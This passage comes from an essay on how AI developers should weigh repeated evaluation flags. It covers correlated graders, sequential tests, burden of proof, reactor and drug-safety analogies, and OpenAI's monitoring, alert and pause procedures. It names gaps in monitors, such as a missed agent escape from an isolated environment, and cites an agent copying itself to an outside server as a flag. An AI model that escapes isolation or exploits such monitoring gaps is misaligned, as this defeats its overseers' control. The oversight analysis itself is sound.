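If flags are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so three flags with a ratio of 8 each have a combined ratio of 512. Flags are independent here if, for a model known to be harmless, one false positive does not make the next more likely. Under this assumption, the 5% false-positive rate in the running example covers accidents in individual rounds, but not a shared artefact that affects every round.

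Let d be the probability of a flag in one round if the model is dangerous, and f the probability if it is harmless and the test is sound. Let a be the probability that a shared artefact would make a harmless model flag as often as a dangerous one. A dangerous model then returns n flags in n rounds with probability dⁿ. A harmless model can do the same in two ways. With probability a the artefact is present, and the chance of n flags is dⁿ. With probability 1 − a it is absent, and the chance is fⁿ. So

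likelihood ratio after n flags = dⁿ / (a dⁿ + (1 − a) fⁿ)

With d = 0.4, f = 0.05 and a = 0.1, and a prior probability of danger of 1%, the results are:

| Flags | Likelihood ratio if independent | Probability of danger | Likelihood ratio with a 10% chance of a shared artefact | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7.5% | 4.7 | 4.5% |
| 2 | 64 | 39% | 8.8 | 8.1% |
| 3 | 512 | 84% | 9.8 | 9.0% |

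Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by dⁿ gives 1 / (a + (1 − a)(f/d)ⁿ). Because f is smaller than d, (f/d)ⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows, and the ratio approaches 1/a. In this case the ratio cannot exceed 10, however many flags there are.

The reason is that the flags are good at ruling out bad luck and useless for ruling out the artefact. After three of them, the probability that the model is harmless and was merely unlucky is under 2%. The probability that it is harmless and the test is faulty is 89%, and the remaining 9% is danger. A fourth flag cannot separate the last two, since both predict it equally well. Other evidence can:

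| New evidence after three flags from one test | Probability of danger |
|---|---|
| A fourth flag from the same test | 9.2% |
| A flag from a different test, with its own separate 10% chance of an artefact | 32% |
| A check that lowers a from 10% to 1% | 46% |
| A check that excludes the artefact | 84% |
| A check that confirms the artefact | 1% |

An afternoon spent on the grader is therefore more useful than another month of the same flags or a rule that requires more of them, because no number of flags from this one test would raise the probability above about 9.2%.

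A single strong flag has the same weakness. If its likelihood ratio is 512 but there is a 10% chance that its test is broken, its effective ratio is also only 9.8. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an essay on probability in forensics, compares one strong piece of evidence with ten weaker independent pieces of the same total weight, and finds that doubt about the source weakens the strong piece far more. In our example, three ordinary flags from three different tests, each with its own 10% chance of an artefact, have a combined ratio of about 104, which brings the probability of danger to 51%. A developer that lets one severe flag trigger action should therefore check that flag's test first.

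Too many flags can even be a reason to distrust them. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses police line-ups in which witnesses pick out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. It adds a 1% chance that the line-up is biased, in which case witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time regardless of guilt. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%, and beyond a certain point each further witness who agrees lowers it, because perfect agreement suggests bias.

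Our formula levels off instead of falling because it assumes that the artefact produces flags only as often as real danger does. Suppose instead that a broken grader flags 90% of rounds for any model, and that the chance of such a grader is again 10%. The likelihood ratio is then 3.3 after one flag, 2.7 after two and 1.8 after three. If a test should catch a dangerous model only 40% of the time but flags every round, someone ought to inspect the test. The falling ratio isn't evidence that the model is safe, because as it nears 1 it only returns the developer to its original 1%, with no usable test result.

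### How faulty and how related are real tests?

The 10% chance of an artefact was a made-up figure, but recent audits suggest it is not unreasonably high. *Veritas* (2026) examined the official graders of six benchmarks for AI agents and confirmed each fault it found by running an example that exposed it.

| Benchmark | Tasks audited | Tasks with a confirmed fault | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|---|
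| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 (33%) | Accepts a wrong answer or rejects a correct one |
| τ²-bench | 146 | 57 (39%) | Accepts a near miss, or an agent that did nothing passes its database check |
| DeepSWE | 106 | 36 (34%) | Gives full marks to a correct fix with one part removed |
| MCP-Atlas | 500 | 72 (14%) | Changes its verdict on identical input |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 6 (9%) | Accepts corrupted output |
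| TB-Science 0.1 | 70 | 3 (4%) | Accepts corrupted output |

The same model graded all 500 MCP-Atlas tasks, so its quirks could affect every result. Most of these faults make a grader too generous, which would raise capability scores and produce flags, but others hide ability. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that did nothing would pass 38% of the airline tasks in an earlier version of τ-bench. It also found that changes to websites had lowered one agent's score on part of another benchmark by 28 percentage points.

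These percentages are not estimates of a. A suite can contain many faulty tasks and still rank models sensibly, and a fault matters here only if it would have produced the flag in question. The six benchmarks measure general ability, and developers may build their safety tests more carefully. Even so, a developer that has not audited a test would struggle to defend a value of a well below 10%.

Shared graders are the best-measured source of dependence. Developers often use language models to judge transcripts, sometimes several at once, and researchers express the value of such a panel as an effective number of independent judges:

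effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, and found them worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, while independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with a predicted 99.99%. The questions had nothing to do with dangerous behaviour, so the exact figures may not carry over to safety tests.

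Using more accurate graders does not prevent correlated errors. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.56 among three leading models from different companies, although each was over 90% accurate. Adding five weaker models to a panel of six leading ones raised the effective number of independent graders from 1.9 to 3.8. But the three leading models alone gave the most accurate majority verdicts, so a developer may have to choose between the most accurate panel and the most independent one.

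Asking the same model again can add almost no information. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), doubling the ratings from ten to twenty raised the effective number of independent ratings from 1.116 to 1.123 for the most correlated model. Different types of graders can also make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper kind of automated judge, and the language models repeated nearly all of one such judge's confident errors.

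Related questions have a similar effect. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, derives about 45 questions from each rule. A model that gets one of a rule's questions right tends to get the rest right, so the whole benchmark carries about as much information as 130 independent questions. A biology test with many variants of a few laboratory problems could have the same defect.

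### Can a developer declare the count away?

In the example, a developer could conveniently lower the estimated probability of danger from 84% to 9% by arguing that three flags are related, without disputing any of them. The developer can always find some relation, since any two tests of a model share at least the model, and usually some software and staff.

One remedy is to sort tests into families before running them, grouping those that depend on a common component because one failure there could produce flags in all of them. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) sorts faults by whether they arise in the reference solutions, the evaluation scripts, the task instructions or the computing environment, and these categories could serve as a checklist. A rule could then count repeated flags within a family as one until a check excludes a common fault, and count flags from different families separately.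 The developer could still discover an unexpected connection between families later, but an experiment would have to support that finding, and the rule would need to specify who must provide the experiment.

It also helps to write down in advance what counts as a fault. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) has auditors ask whether a competent developer who had read only the prompt could reliably produce a passing solution. If so, a failure is the agent's own. For a safety flag, auditors might ask whether a competent and harmless model, given the same instructions and tools, would have done what the flagged model did.

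Families chosen in advance may still be wrong. Hossain and colleagues preregistered predictions that judges built on the same model family, or given the same style of prompt, would share more errors. On one dataset neither prediction held, and judges from the same model family were slightly less correlated than others. On another, the prediction about model families held. The effect of grouping also varies widely. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), grouping questions by subject made only a modest difference to most model comparisons, but in one it cut the effective number of questions by a factor of more than 30. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found practically no effect from grouping people's judgments by prompt.

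A developer that claims its flags are related should be able to measure the relation, for instance by running the tests on models whose status it already knows. It should measure this at the score that triggers a flag, because dependence at the average can be quite different. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) reports a dataset whose 1,000 rows held as much information as 217 independent observations for estimating the median and 621 for estimating the 95th percentile. Older models with a long record of safe use suit these measurements, but they cannot reveal every artefact. A loophole in a grader may be too difficult for them to find, in which case it would produce flags only when a more capable model is tested.

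Fixed families also give developers an incentive to use the same grader and environment for every test, because the whole suite is then one family and the count can never rise above one. A rule can prevent this by requiring at least two families for each danger, with different graders, environments and sources of questions. This costs more than running one test repeatedly, so developers may not do it unless the rule requires it.

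## How many flags should trigger safeguards

The simplest rule sets a number of flags at which the developer must act. To choose the number, the developer needs to know how often a harmless model would reach it and how often a dangerous one would fall short. Suppose the developer runs 20 independent tests for the same danger, and each test flags a harmless model 5% of the time and a dangerous one 40% of the time, as in the running example.

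| Flags needed for action | Harmless model reaches the number | Dangerous model falls short |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | less than 0.01% |
| 2 | 26% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 5.1% |

At four flags the two kinds of error are equally likely, and a developer that worries more about missing a danger might choose three.

These error rates hold only for 20 tests. With 60, a harmless model would raise at least three flags 58% of the time, so a three-flag rule that does not fix the number of tests does not limit false alarms. The error rates also assume that all 20 tests check for the same danger. If each checked for a different one, and the model had only one of them, the model would raise at least three flags only 14% of the time, so a three-flag rule would usually miss the danger. A developer should therefore count flags separately for each danger.

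The table also assumes that false positives occur independently. If they can cluster, the developer knows only that a harmless model averages one false flag per 20 tests. The model could raise three flags in as many as a third of all 20-test series and none in the rest, which gives the same average. To limit this worst case to 5%, the developer would need tests with a false-positive rate of 0.75% each under a three-flag rule, or 0.25% under a one-flag rule. *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (Bax, Sarkar and Shtoff, 2024) uses the same trade-off for online experiments, where an analyst who requires a significant result at several looks can apply a less strict test at each look. This trade-off is a good reason to require repeated flags when a developer's tests cannot reach very low false-positive rates.

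### The cost of looking again

Developers usually look at test results as they arrive, and each look is another chance of a false alarm. In "Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data" (1969), Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how quickly these chances add up. They considered researchers who test at the 5% level for an effect that doesn't exist, then repeatedly add a batch of data and test all the data again. The table compares their results for normally distributed data with the figures for separate tests on fresh data.

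| Number of looks | At least one false alarm, accumulating data | At least one false alarm, fresh data each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |
| 20 | 25% | 64% |
| 50 | 32% | 92% |

The false-positive rate rises more slowly with accumulating data because successive tests share most of their observations. But it never levels off, so researchers who keep testing will eventually find a significant result. Armitage and colleagues made a separate calculation for yes-or-no data such as flags. R-bloggers' *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) describes a simulation that reproduced the first significant figure of nearly all those results.

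The middle column applies to a team that adds 100 runs to an evaluation every week and retests the total, and the right-hand column to one that tests each new version afresh. Either team can compensate with a stricter test at each look. James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* reports McPherson's finding that a threshold of 1.07% at each of ten looks keeps the overall rate at 5%. McPherson also wanted investigators to fix the number and timing of the looks in the trial protocol, which is difficult for a developer that doesn't know how many versions it will train.

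### Deciding after every round

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test does not need the number of looks to be fixed in advance. Wald devised the test during the Second World War and set it out in *Sequential Analysis* (1947).

1. The developer chooses two error rates: α, the chance of acting against a harmless model, and β, the chance of clearing a dangerous one. Here α is 5% and β is 10%.
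2. It calculates an upper limit, (1 − β)/α = 0.90/0.05 = 18, and a lower limit, β/(1 − α) = 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105.
3. It starts with a likelihood ratio of 1 and updates it after every round. A flag multiplies the ratio by 8 and a clean round multiplies it by 0.63.
4. If the ratio reaches 18, the developer acts. If the ratio falls to 0.105, the developer clears the model. Anywhere in between, it runs another round.

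| Results in order | Likelihood ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| One flag | 8 | Test again |
| Two flags | 64 | Act |
| Flag, two clean rounds, flag | 26 | Act |
| Flag, three clean rounds, flag | 16 | Test again |
| Five clean rounds | 0.100 | Clear the model |
| Flag, ten clean rounds | 0.081 | Clear the model |

Two flags trigger action unless three or more clean rounds fall between them. The same applies to clean rounds before the first flag.

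The upper limit of 18 keeps the false alarm rate to at most about 5%. Any sequence of results that brings the ratio to 18 is at least 18 times as probable from a dangerous model as from a harmless one. A dangerous model produces such a sequence about 90% of the time, so a harmless model can do so at most about 90%/18 = 5% of the time. False alarms are rarer than planned because a flag usually carries the ratio well past 18. In this example, the test raises a false alarm for about 2.2% of harmless models and clears about 9.5% of dangerous ones.

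Wald's test is faster on average, taking 6.6 rounds if the model is harmless and 5.8 if it is dangerous. A developer that fixed the number of rounds in advance would need 12, and would act on three flags, to keep both errors within the same limits.

The lower limit is harder to use, because developers do not stop testing after five clean rounds. An *e-value* allows a rule without one. It is a score that can never be negative and whose average is at most 1 if the model is harmless. One can think of it as the winnings of a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets against the model's harmlessness at fair odds. The running likelihood ratio qualifies, since a harmless model multiplies it by 8 in 5% of rounds and by 0.63 in the other 95%, which averages exactly 1. The mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that such a gambler has at most a 1/k chance of ever reaching k units, however long the game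 lasts:

probability that the score ever reaches 1/α ≤ α

With α at 5%, the developer acts when the ratio reaches 20. In the running example, this again means acting on the second flag if at most two clean rounds came before it. But the developer can now check the ratio after every round, indefinitely, and the total chance of a false alarm stays below 5%.

The drawback is that each clean round lowers the ratio, so later flags take longer to raise it to 20. After 20 clean rounds the ratio is about 0.0001, and it would take six flags in a row to reach 20. That is sensible if all versions are equally dangerous, as the example assumes, but a later version may acquire an ability that earlier ones lacked. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a remedy for factory inspection, which here means resetting the ratio to 1 whenever it falls below 1. A developer that did this would detect a newly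 dangerous model after about six rounds on average, but it would lose the lifetime guarantee and get a false alarm about once in 150 rounds, or every three years if it tested weekly. For a company that keeps training new versions, this seems the better choice.

These calculations assume that rounds are independent once we know whether the model is dangerous. Ville's guarantee needs only the slightly weaker condition that a harmless model's chance of a flag stays at or below 5% in every round, whatever happened in earlier rounds. An artefact shared across rounds violates even this condition, and it also limits what we can conclude from repeated flags on one test.

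### Setting the trigger by cost

Some statisticians don't think the number of looks should matter. In *Sequential Medical Trials*, Anscombe (1963) argued that error rates are the wrong basis for interpreting data. He preferred the likelihood principle, under which the evidence depends only on how probable the observed results are under each hypothesis. On this view, a flag with a likelihood ratio of 8 is equally strong evidence whether the developer planned one look or fifty. The developer still needs to record every clean round, because leaving them out would inflate the ratio.

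Anscombe's position requires another way to decide when to act, and the usual one is to compare costs. Let p be the current probability that the model is dangerous. Let C be the cost of a safeguard that turns out to be unnecessary, and M the cost of a miss, the harm that the safeguard would have prevented. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, and not acting has an expected cost of pM. The developer should act when

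pM > (1 − p)C, which is the same as p > C/(C + M)

If M is 50 times C, the trigger is 1/51, or about 2%. In the running example, one flag raises the probability of danger from 1% to 7.5%, so one flag suffices. If M is only 5 times C, the trigger is 1/6, or about 17%. One flag isn't enough, but two flags raise the probability to 39%, which is. The formula compares acting now with never acting, so a developer that could get another result within hours, at little risk, might reasonably wait for it.

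Using conventional error rates can mean making an unstated judgement about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If the initial probability of danger is 1%, Wald's upper limit of 18 means triggering safeguards when that probability reaches 15%. This trigger is right only if a miss is about 5.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Someone who worries about catastrophes would probably choose a much higher ratio.

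Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, make a similar criticism of tests that measure how much a model helps people cause harm. They argue that a miss is worse than a false alarm, and recommend at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. They also want lenient corrections for multiple tests, because strict ones can hide real risks. However, they keep the false-alarm rate at the usual 5%. In the running example, lowering β from 10% to 5% without changing α would raise the number of clean rounds needed to clear the model from five to seven, but the developer would still act only after two flags. To act sooner, the developer must accept more false alarms.

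### Cheap safeguards first

No single number of flags suits every safeguard, because some safeguards are much more burdensome than others. Closer monitoring takes some staff time and computing power, while a pause could lose a company its lead over competitors. Each safeguard therefore has its own C and M. The ratios below are invented. The flags arrive in successive rounds, and the starting probability is 1%.

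| Safeguard | M divided by C | Probability that triggers it | Flags needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring and an investigation | 50 | 2% | 1 |
| Restricted access | 5 | 17% | 2 |
| Pause | 1 | 50% | 3 |

The ratio for a pause is low partly because the earlier safeguards are already in place. If monitoring and restricted access prevent most of the harm, a pause can prevent only what remains. If those safeguards fail, or the danger is inside the company, where restrictions on customers don't help, M is larger and the pause should come earlier.

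Graded responses also make false alarms easier to tolerate. A harmless model will often trigger extra monitoring, but this is a small burden and produces evidence for the next decision. If a pause is the only response, staff have a strong reason to explain away the first flag. With graded responses, however, a developer might treat each small step as having dealt with the problem. The rule should therefore keep counting flags after a safeguard takes effect, and specify which results would allow the safeguard to be lifted.

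### How well can developers know the numbers?

You don't need precise costs to apply the rule. From a starting probability of 1%, one flag justifies any safeguard for which M is more than about 12 times C, and two flags justify any safeguard for which M is more than about 1.5 times C. Two people who put the ratio of M to C at 20 and 90 would both act on the first flag. They are more likely to disagree about the starting probability. Someone who started at 10% would already be above the 2% trigger and would want closer monitoring before the first flag.

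A more serious problem is that the developer pays for an unneeded pause (C), while other people would bear most of the harm from a missed weapons capability (M). If the developer considers only its own losses, it will require too many flags before triggering safeguards, even if its statistics are perfect.

A developer can in principle measure the false-positive rate by running its tests on older models that it has good reason to think harmless. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 5%, it would need 59 independent rounds without a flag. If the true rate were 10%, Wald's test in the running example would trigger safeguards for about 11% of harmless models instead of 2.2%.

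Developers will find it much harder to learn how often a dangerous model would return a flag, because they have few models known to be dangerous in the relevant way. They can deliberately train a model to misbehave, but it may not resemble one that became dangerous by accident. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that judging the sensitivity of tests is difficult in such a young field. In their theoretical model, the chance of detecting that a system has crossed a danger threshold starts at zero and grows as the system moves further beyond it. A rule designed around clearly dangerous models may therefore miss one that has only just become dangerous. If such a model returned a flag in 15% of rounds instead of 40%, it would pass the test about 73% of the time. This is a strong reason not to treat five clean rounds as proof of safety. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a statistically insignificant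 result does not show that a model is safe, and they ask researchers to test separately whether any effect lies within limits set in advance.

### Reactor inspections and a repealed count

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used a count-based rule since 2000 to decide how closely to supervise nuclear power plants. It rates each inspection finding Green, White, Yellow or Red, in order of increasing safety significance, and uses the same colours for indicators of plant performance. A table called the Action Matrix maps the number and colour of these inputs to a response. The October 2024 edition of the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* counted three White inputs in one area of performance as equivalent to one Yellow, but the current edition, which took effect on 14 May 2026, no longer does.

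| Column | Main response | Inputs, October 2024 edition | Inputs, May 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Routine inspection | All Green | All Green, or White findings that the operator identified itself |
| 2 | Extra inspection | One or two White in one area | Any number of other White inputs |
| 3 | Broader inspection and a meeting with senior managers | Three White in one area, or one Yellow | One Yellow |
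| 4 | Improvement plan under NRC oversight, with orders possible | Several Yellow, one Red, or repeated or multiple degraded areas | Several Yellow, or one Red |
| 5 | Shutdown order | Unacceptable performance overall | Unacceptable performance overall |

In its manual's contents list, the NRC (2026) still gave the May edition as current on 28 August.

Some features of the matrix would suit AI developers. Each column brings in more senior people, from a branch chief in column 2 to the commissioners in column 4, so someone with authority eventually has to look at the whole record. A plant in column 4 stays there until it meets written conditions, even if it has no open findings. Even under the new edition, an operator with several White inputs in one area is expected to look for a common cause.

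The reasons for dropping the count bear directly on whether AI developers should adopt one. Mirela Gavrilas, then the NRC's executive director for operations, explained them to the commissioners in *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025). Congress and the White House had told the agency to become more efficient and reduce unnecessary burdens. She argued that each White finding reflects a low to moderate risk and should get a proportionate response, however many there are. She noted that no plant had reached column 3 through accumulated White inputs since 2015. She acknowledged that a plant with persistent problems might now remain in column 2 longer than it should, but the agency could depart from the matrix in such a case.

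Two of the five commissioners objected. Crowell thought the same record might show that the rule was working as intended (*Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-25-0045*). Marzano called the change premature (*Commissioner Marzano's comments on SECY-25-0045*). Another revision would stop counting White findings that operators had identified themselves, after which three White findings might be a better sign of real decline. The Commission approved both changes in January 2026.

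The record is weaker evidence for repeal than it looks. Gavrilas counted 84 findings above Green from 2015 to 2024. If these had been spread randomly across about 95 reactors, the chance that any reactor would have had three in one calendar year was only around 10%, and lower still for three in one area of performance. A decade without a trigger is therefore what we would expect if no plant was in serious decline, and it does not show whether the threshold was useful. The argument about proportion also has a gap, because the risk of each finding is separate from what several findings together reveal about management.

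The NRC has better evidence on this from another count. Its inspectors label minor findings with an underlying cause, such as human error or a failure to correct known problems, and a plant with enough findings of one kind has a "cross-cutting theme". Gavrilas cites an agency review in which plants that reached this threshold were at least twice as likely as others to leave column 1 within the next year. She recommended ending the White count but, in the same paper, used this result to argue for keeping the themes. A doubling of risk is modest, roughly enough to justify a closer look but not a shutdown. Still, it shows that a count of individually minor findings can predict trouble.

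She also warns about thresholds. In 2015 the NRC began requiring six findings with a common cause, rather than four, to identify a theme. Under the old threshold, plants would have had 89 themes since then, half of them lasting only one assessment period. Under the new rules, which also introduced broader categories, they had 18. Some inspectors considered the thresholds too high to be useful, and as a plant approached one, inspectors and operators spent more effort deciding how to label the next finding. AI developers should expect similar arguments over whether a result counts as the third flag.

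The current edition keeps thresholds for the broad categories, at 20 findings a year for human performance and 12 for identifying and resolving problems. *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (Morgan Lewis, 2026) reports that other revisions cut the resources for safety inspection by about 38%. If findings fell in proportion, a plant that would once have had 20 human performance findings in a year would have about 12, below the threshold, although nothing about the plant had changed. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026) records the commissioners' instruction to re-examine the thresholds, which seems necessary.

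### Two cases of liver injury

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a much smaller count. Some drugs cause fatal liver failure in perhaps one patient in 10,000, which is too rare for a trial of a few thousand people to detect reliably, so the FDA looks for a milder, more common liver injury. The rule is called Hy's law after Hyman Zimmerman, a liver specialist who observed that patients often died when a drug damaged their liver cells enough to cause jaundice.

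The FDA's 2009 guidance, *Drug-Induced Liver Injury: Premarketing Clinical Evaluation*, sets out the criteria for a Hy's law case. The patient's liver enzymes must rise to at least three times the upper limit of normal, and bilirubin, the pigment that causes jaundice, must rise above twice its own upper limit. The patient must show no initial sign of blocked bile flow, and doctors must have found no other explanation, such as viral hepatitis or another drug. Raised enzymes should also be more common in patients on the drug than in the control group. The FDA calls one such case in a drug's trials worrisome and two highly predictive of severe liver injury once many more people take the drug.

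Two cases can be such strong evidence because they rarely occur by chance. For illustration, if one patient in 10,000 would meet the criteria without the drug, a trial of 2,000 patients would have an 18% chance of at least one such case but only a 1.8% chance of at least two. The number of cases also gives a rough estimate of the danger. About one in ten patients with this kind of injury dies or needs a transplant, so two cases among 1,000 patients suggest that about one patient in 5,000 would die or need a transplant. Most trials of 1,000 patients would include no such deaths.

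The guidance supports the rule with examples of past drugs. Dilevalol, a blood-pressure drug, produced two cases among about 1,000 patients. The FDA did not approve it, and patients in Portugal later died of liver injury. Tasosartan, another blood-pressure drug, produced one case, after which the FDA asked for much more trial data and the manufacturer abandoned the drug. The diabetes drug troglitazone reached the US market in 1997 although two of about 2,500 trial patients had developed jaundice. Its manufacturer withdrew it in 2000 after dozens of reports of liver failure.

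These examples are persuasive, but the FDA chose them with hindsight, and nobody can know how many of the drugs companies abandoned would have proved safe. The rule also misses some dangers. The painkiller bromfenac had no Hy's law cases in its trials, but its manufacturer withdrew it within a year of launch because of liver failure, mostly in patients who took it for longer than recommended. The criteria also do not predict liver failure well for individual patients. Vincent Lo Re and colleagues (2015) examined records of more than 15,000 people with suspected drug-induced liver injury, 30 of whom developed acute liver failure. The criteria identified 68% of those 30, but only about 2% of the patients who met the criteria developed it. Many of the suspected cases may have had other causes, which doctors in a drug trial would have tried to exclude.

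An AI test that flags 5% of harmless models is much less specific than a Hy's law case, and a developer could adopt the two-case rule only for flags that are nearly as specific as those cases. An agent copying itself to an outside server might be specific enough, but a biology score slightly above its alert threshold would not be.

Even two Hy's law cases do not always keep a drug off the market. Tolvaptan slows the growth of kidney cysts in an inherited disease that can destroy the kidneys. Its trials produced three cases, and investigators estimated from them that about one in 4,000 long-term users would suffer liver failure. The FDA declined to approve it for this disease in 2013. In 2018, after another trial with more frequent liver tests, it approved the drug with required monitoring and restricted distribution.

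## Who must show that a flag is a false positive

A Hy's law case counts only after doctors have looked for another cause of the liver injury and found none, so the count is uncertain until they finish. An AI developer that counts flags has the same problem more often, because most flags have at least one possible innocent explanation. The number of flags that still count after a few months depends heavily on who has the burden of proof.

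### Four choices in one burden

"Burden of proof" sounds like a single choice between the people who want to carry on and the people who want to stop. In practice a rule has to make four choices:

1. who must produce the explanation for a flag
2. how convincing the explanation must be
3. how long they have to produce it
4. what happens to the model if the question is still open when the time runs out

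The second choice can matter more than the first. In the running example, one flag raises the probability of danger from 1% to 7.5%. Suppose an investigation finds nothing that favours either side, so the probability stays at 7.5%.

| Who must prove what | Standard | Probability of the claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those who want to stop must show that the model is dangerous | More likely than not | 7.5% | Carry on |
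| Those who want to carry on must show that it is harmless | More likely than not | 92.5% | Carry on |
| Those who want to carry on must show that it is harmless | 99% certain | 92.5% | Stop |

In this example, shifting the burden of proof changes nothing unless the standard of proof also rises. A low standard also lets a team dismiss flags without investigating them. In the version of the example that separated faulty flags from sound ones, about three quarters of all flags came from a test fault, so a team could truthfully call any flag a probable false positive before opening the transcript. A rule can prevent this by requiring evidence about the particular flag.

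Suppose that the flag arrives on a Monday, the release is due on Friday, and an engineer needs two weeks to find out whether a wrong setting was responsible. Everyone agrees on the 7.5%. The developer will release the model on Friday if the default is to carry on, but not if the default is to wait, even though the evidence is the same in both cases. The default also affects how fast people work, since staff who want the release will hurry the investigation only if the release has to wait for it.

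American drug law once had the permissive default. Under a 1938 statute, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. When Richardson-Merrell applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in September 1960, the FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had no proof that it was dangerous. The drug stayed off the market only because she was unusually stubborn. She repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period, until doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects in late 1961. Congress reversed the default the next year, and since then a company has needed the FDA's approval before selling a new drug.

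A rule also needs a default for what happens during the investigation. If the model keeps running while people investigate, the deadline should be short, because it limits how long the model can do damage. If the model is already on hold, a longer deadline costs money but adds little danger.

### OpenAI's thirty minutes

OpenAI's post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) contains a rule that settles all four choices. When OpenAI's monitors detect a probable breach of an important security barrier, they send a highest-priority alert to the safety, security and research teams. If the teams cannot "conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive", OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

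This rule appears strict. Those who want to continue bear the burden of proof, the standard is close to certainty, and the default is to stop. In the running example, a team that was 92.5% sure its model was harmless would have to pause.

The rule covers less than its wording suggests. OpenAI required the monitoring for evaluations and reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks, but only when they involved tools and a model at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. After deciding on 7 August that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, the company extended the requirement to all other Astra inference that involved tools. The rule would not cover a biology score above its alert threshold. It also would not cover lower-priority alerts, so whoever sets the priorities in effect decides which alerts have a deadline and a default.

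The word "expected" leaves several things open. OpenAI did not say who decides when the three teams disagree, what happens to teams that carry on, or under what conditions work can resume. "The activity" could mean one agent's session, a whole training run, or all work with the model. These gaps matter in practice. In September a training run continued for about two and a half hours after an alert, and OpenAI reported "confusion around whether it should have been stopped", according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

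"Conclusively" is also hard to define, because a team with half an hour may accept whatever convinces the people on the call. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI's process had in some cases wrongly treated an agent's failure to get the information it was seeking as a sign that it had not reached the outside world, although its requests had left the isolated environment.

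The half hour is only part of the delay, because OpenAI separately aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring surfaced a concern. An agent could therefore remain active for an hour after that point even if everyone met their targets. That is a long time to leave an agent attacking a server, though it gives engineers little time to establish what happened. A safer rule would cut the agent's network access as soon as the alert went out and leave the other decisions for the 30 minutes that follow.

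The rule applies to each alert separately, and its high standard doesn't fully make up for that. Suppose "conclusively" means 95% sure, and the teams clear 20 alerts at that level. If their errors are independent, there is a 64% chance that they wrongly cleared at least one. At 99% sure, the chance is still 18%. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking misalignment flags across training steps, which informs decisions about whether to continue a run. But that is weaker than requiring a decision, and a rule for a series of alerts would have to specify how many cleared alerts trigger a review of the clearances.

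OpenAI has since changed much of the system around the rule. Its post of 29 October, *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), describes several layers of automated review before any human response. Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports that, for sensitive work, the last layer compares the agent's transcript with network logs before it alerts anyone. Software can therefore clear a flag without a person's agreement. According to The Tribune, the monitoring by then covered every RL run and evaluation with models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, as well as all internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Business Today describes responders who can investigate and take action, but mentions no deadline or default. Mediafax reports that the September delay led OpenAI to revise its procedures for intervening.

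Some defaults are now built into the infrastructure. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system, announced on 9 November, that can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If Control Room fails, all output stops. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI also requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. These defaults are strong, but they don't settle a disputed alert. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that someone or something must still decide to intervene before the 35 seconds begin.

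OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) applies the same idea to the stages of development. A model needs one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before public release. This puts the burden on the developer before each stage, even if nothing has raised a flag. The company's Safety Advisory Group, made up of its own leaders, "may" review the resulting determinations, which leaves open when its review is required.

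### How drug makers may discard a failed test

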